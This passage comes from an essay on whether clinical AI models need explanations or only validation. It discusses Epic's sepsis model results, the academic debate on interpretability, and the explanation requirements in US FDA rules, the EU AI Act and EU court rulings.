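But the model was proprietary, and someone who saw a list of its covariates could have raised one of its suspected faults before any hospital used it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, say that the model's use of antibiotics as a covariate may have contributed to its poor performance. Doctors usually prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the score could simply reflect that suspicion.

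Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are harder to read. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, and that each hospital trains it on local data. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | Patients above that score who developed sepsis |
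|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second beat it in all four. The less readable model did better here, although the change of structure was only one of several improvements.

The table also shows why each hospital needs its own tests. A score of 30 would be above the threshold in Michigan and Oregon but below it in the other two systems. A doctor couldn't have learned this from an explanation of one patient's score. Even in Oregon, about three out of four patients above the threshold didn't develop sepsis.

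Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within the first hour, before they had a blood count. Their study also doesn't show whether the alerts helped patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, though no one had yet published an external validation across several centres, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first. Many hospitals therefore had neither an explanation they could check nor the evidence London would ask for.

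### Averages and the patient in the bed

In *Stop comparing spells*, Mangalam and Kiyono (2026) defend mechanistic reasoning, or asking whether a method captures what is happening in the body. They object that validation measures average performance across a population and can't guarantee that a model works for "this patient, now".

This is true, but readable models have the same limitation, and drug trials report averages too. Understanding the model is useful because it helps a doctor add what she knows about this particular patient, including when to overrule the prediction:

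| What the doctor knows | What she needs to know about the model |
|---|---|
| Patient A also has a collapsed lung | Which covariates it uses, so that she can see that this isn't one of them |
| Nobody ever confirmed Patient A's asthma | What it would predict without asthma (10.9%) |
| Hospitals usually send people with asthma to intensive care | That asthma lowers the predicted risk, and how hospitals treated the patients in the records |

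The first row requires only documentation. The other two require an answer about a covariate, which a doctor can get by asking a what-if question, without understanding the whole model.

Mangalam and Kiyono separate three properties that people often confuse. A method is interpretable if people can read its reasoning, mechanistically valid if it reflects real biology, and interrogable if people can test how it behaves. For example, people can test whether a neural network's prediction would change if a patient's lactate were lower, even when they can't read the network's reasoning.

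Their example of a method that is interpretable but may not be valid is the correction of the QT interval for heart rate. This interval, measured on a heart trace, gets shorter as the heart beats faster, so doctors correct it before judging whether it is dangerously long. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, and Fridericia's divides it by the cube root.

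At 100 beats a minute, or 0.6 seconds between beats, Bazett's formula corrects a measured QT interval of 360 milliseconds to 465, and Fridericia's corrects it to 427. With a cut-off of 450, the interval is too long by Bazett's formula but not by Fridericia's. Only evidence about patients can show which formula is the better guide, even though anyone can read both. Mangalam and Kiyono add that clinicians may not know which formula their machine uses.

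Mangalam and Kiyono also consider the strongest case against their view. Suppose one model predicts cardiac arrest from five well-understood measurements and catches 75% of cases, while another uses hundreds of covariates in ways nobody can interpret and catches 85%. For every 1,000 patients who have a cardiac arrest, the second model would warn doctors about 100 more. Mangalam and Kiyono would accept it only if researchers had seriously tried and failed to build an interpretable model that matched it, had tested the second model's behaviour thoroughly, and had found a large enough benefit.

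That is a demanding standard, and London could fairly ask what happens to those 100 patients while researchers keep trying. But the comparison leaves out false alarms. If the second model raised ten times as many, doctors might start ignoring it.

Mangalam and Kiyono also argue that people could have predicted well-known failures if they had been able to read the models. In one, networks trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays were identifying which hospital had taken the image. In another, a widely used algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted the cost of their care as a stand-in for their medical needs. An explanation of the covariates might have exposed the first problem, but it could easily have missed the second, because the covariates might have been sensible for predicting costs. The mistake was the choice of outcome, which people could have found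 in good documentation.

### What can a doctor tell the patient?

A doctor also has to give patients reasons for a recommendation. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* (Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that may make this difficult. It distinguishes yeast infections of the blood from bacterial ones using routine results, such as platelet counts, and whether doctors had previously found the yeast *Candida* on the patient. Among more than 12,000 infections, it correctly identified 70% of the yeast infections and 58% of the bacterial ones.

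Older models that use known risk factors have similar figures. But Giacobbe and colleagues, who treat such infections, say they could not make the prediction themselves from platelets and other nonspecific results. If models like this improve, doctors may have to accept some predictions that nobody can explain in medical terms. Giacobbe and colleagues worry about what this would mean for informed consent.

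Patients can probably choose without knowing the model's reasons, though. Patient A needs to know the risk at home, the risk in hospital, how certain those figures are, and what the other options are. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which gives the reasons for a judgement, from a justification, which shows that the judgement is a good one. "You have asthma" explains Patient A's low prediction but doesn't justify sending the patient home. A trial in which similar patients did as well at home as in hospital would justify it, even if nobody could explain the model.

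Some defenders of black boxes add that doctors are opaque too. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to say why, or may invent a reason afterwards. Giacobbe and colleagues think this comparison is incomplete. It shows that a plausible reason from a doctor isn't always the real one, but a model is much easier to test. A hospital can run it on the same patient a thousand times with different values of BUN, which it can't do with a doctor's judgement.

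### What is the disagreement about?

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, and insist that rigorous testing should be the default. Babic and colleagues accept that a readable model may be the right choice for some decisions. Both sides also agree that the need for explanation depends on the task. Cinà and colleagues think that software for reconstructing medical images faster might not require an explanation, while a model that predicts complications might require one so that clinicians can assess the reasons for a risk.

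They disagree most about who must prove their case when the evidence is incomplete. London expects people who prefer a simpler, less accurate model to show that it benefits patients, whereas Mangalam and Kiyono expect people who prefer a black box to show that no readable model would be good enough. In practice, neither side often gets this evidence. Babic and colleagues point out that most AI devices in the United States had reached the market because their makers showed substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

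They also disagree about whether clinicians who examine a model's reasons catch more errors than they cause, which is an empirical question. The trials so far suggest that explanations help little on average and sometimes make clinicians follow bad advice. But few of those trials tested what-if questions, which people on both sides recommend.

### The American rule: can a doctor review the basis?

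None of the main American or European rules plainly requires a hospital to show how every covariate affects a prediction. The American rule comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, under which software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets all of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
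- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of these conditions. FDA reasons that a doctor who must act at once has no time for an independent review, so software for time-critical decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption. A sepsis alarm would therefore count as a device even if it listed the contribution of every covariate.

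For less urgent decisions, a doctor could review the basis of the invented pneumonia model by reading its formula. The law doesn't require every model to provide covariate shares or counterfactuals, and a clear account of the model's logic, data and performance may be enough. A list of SHAP values might not be enough, because a doctor can see what contributed to a prediction and still be unable to judge whether the prediction was reasonable.

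Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its maker has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. American law therefore allows black boxes, which is consistent with London's view that evidence can take the place of understanding.

However, the exemption lets a readable model avoid FDA review because doctors can check it themselves, and a doctor in a hurry might not notice the −0.8 for asthma. The invented model could qualify and still lead doctors to send home patients who then die. Being able to review a model helps only if someone does, and the model still needs testing.

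### The European rules: high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, a category that covers most software used to inform diagnosis or treatment. Annex III separately lists other high-risk uses, including triaging emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, and setting prices for health insurance.

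Articles 13 and 14 apply to both groups. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override it.

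A hospital could use covariate-level explanations to meet these duties, but neither article requires a particular method. A doctor can't sensibly decide when to override the pneumonia model without knowing which covariates it uses, so a list of them seems close to essential. It is less clear whether she also needs to know each covariate's contribution.

If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or basic rights, Article 86 lets them ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it might apply to a patient turned away after emergency triage but might not apply to one whose doctor used an ordinary diagnostic device. "The main elements of the decision" could reasonably include the most important covariates, but the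 article doesn't mention what would have changed the result.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The right in Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, but it depends on the Annex III list of high-risk systems, so patients may find it hard to use before 2 December 2027.

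### What would have changed the result?

The clearest legal support for counterfactual explanations comes from an EU Court of Justice case, C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached that result, and the Court ruled on her rights on 27 February 2025.

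Under EU data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court held that this means an understandable explanation of how the company actually used the person's data to reach the result. A complicated formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

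For Patient A, that could be a sentence such as "the hospital would have admitted you if you did not have asthma". The model's formula alone might fail the Court's test, even though it describes the model completely, because many patients couldn't understand it.

The Court offered the counterfactual as one acceptable form of explanation but didn't require it, and said that a court or regulator may have to weigh the right to an explanation against trade secrets. The ruling also concerns decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. If a doctor considers the prediction alongside everything else she knows, Patient A probably can't rely on the ruling. In an earlier credit case, however, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. A hospital that always followed its model might therefore owe its patients this kind of explanation.

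Such an answer would help Patient A challenge the decision. But if the hospital told Patient B that they would have been sent home if their BUN had been 36, the patient might mistake the answer for medical advice, even if it satisfied the law.
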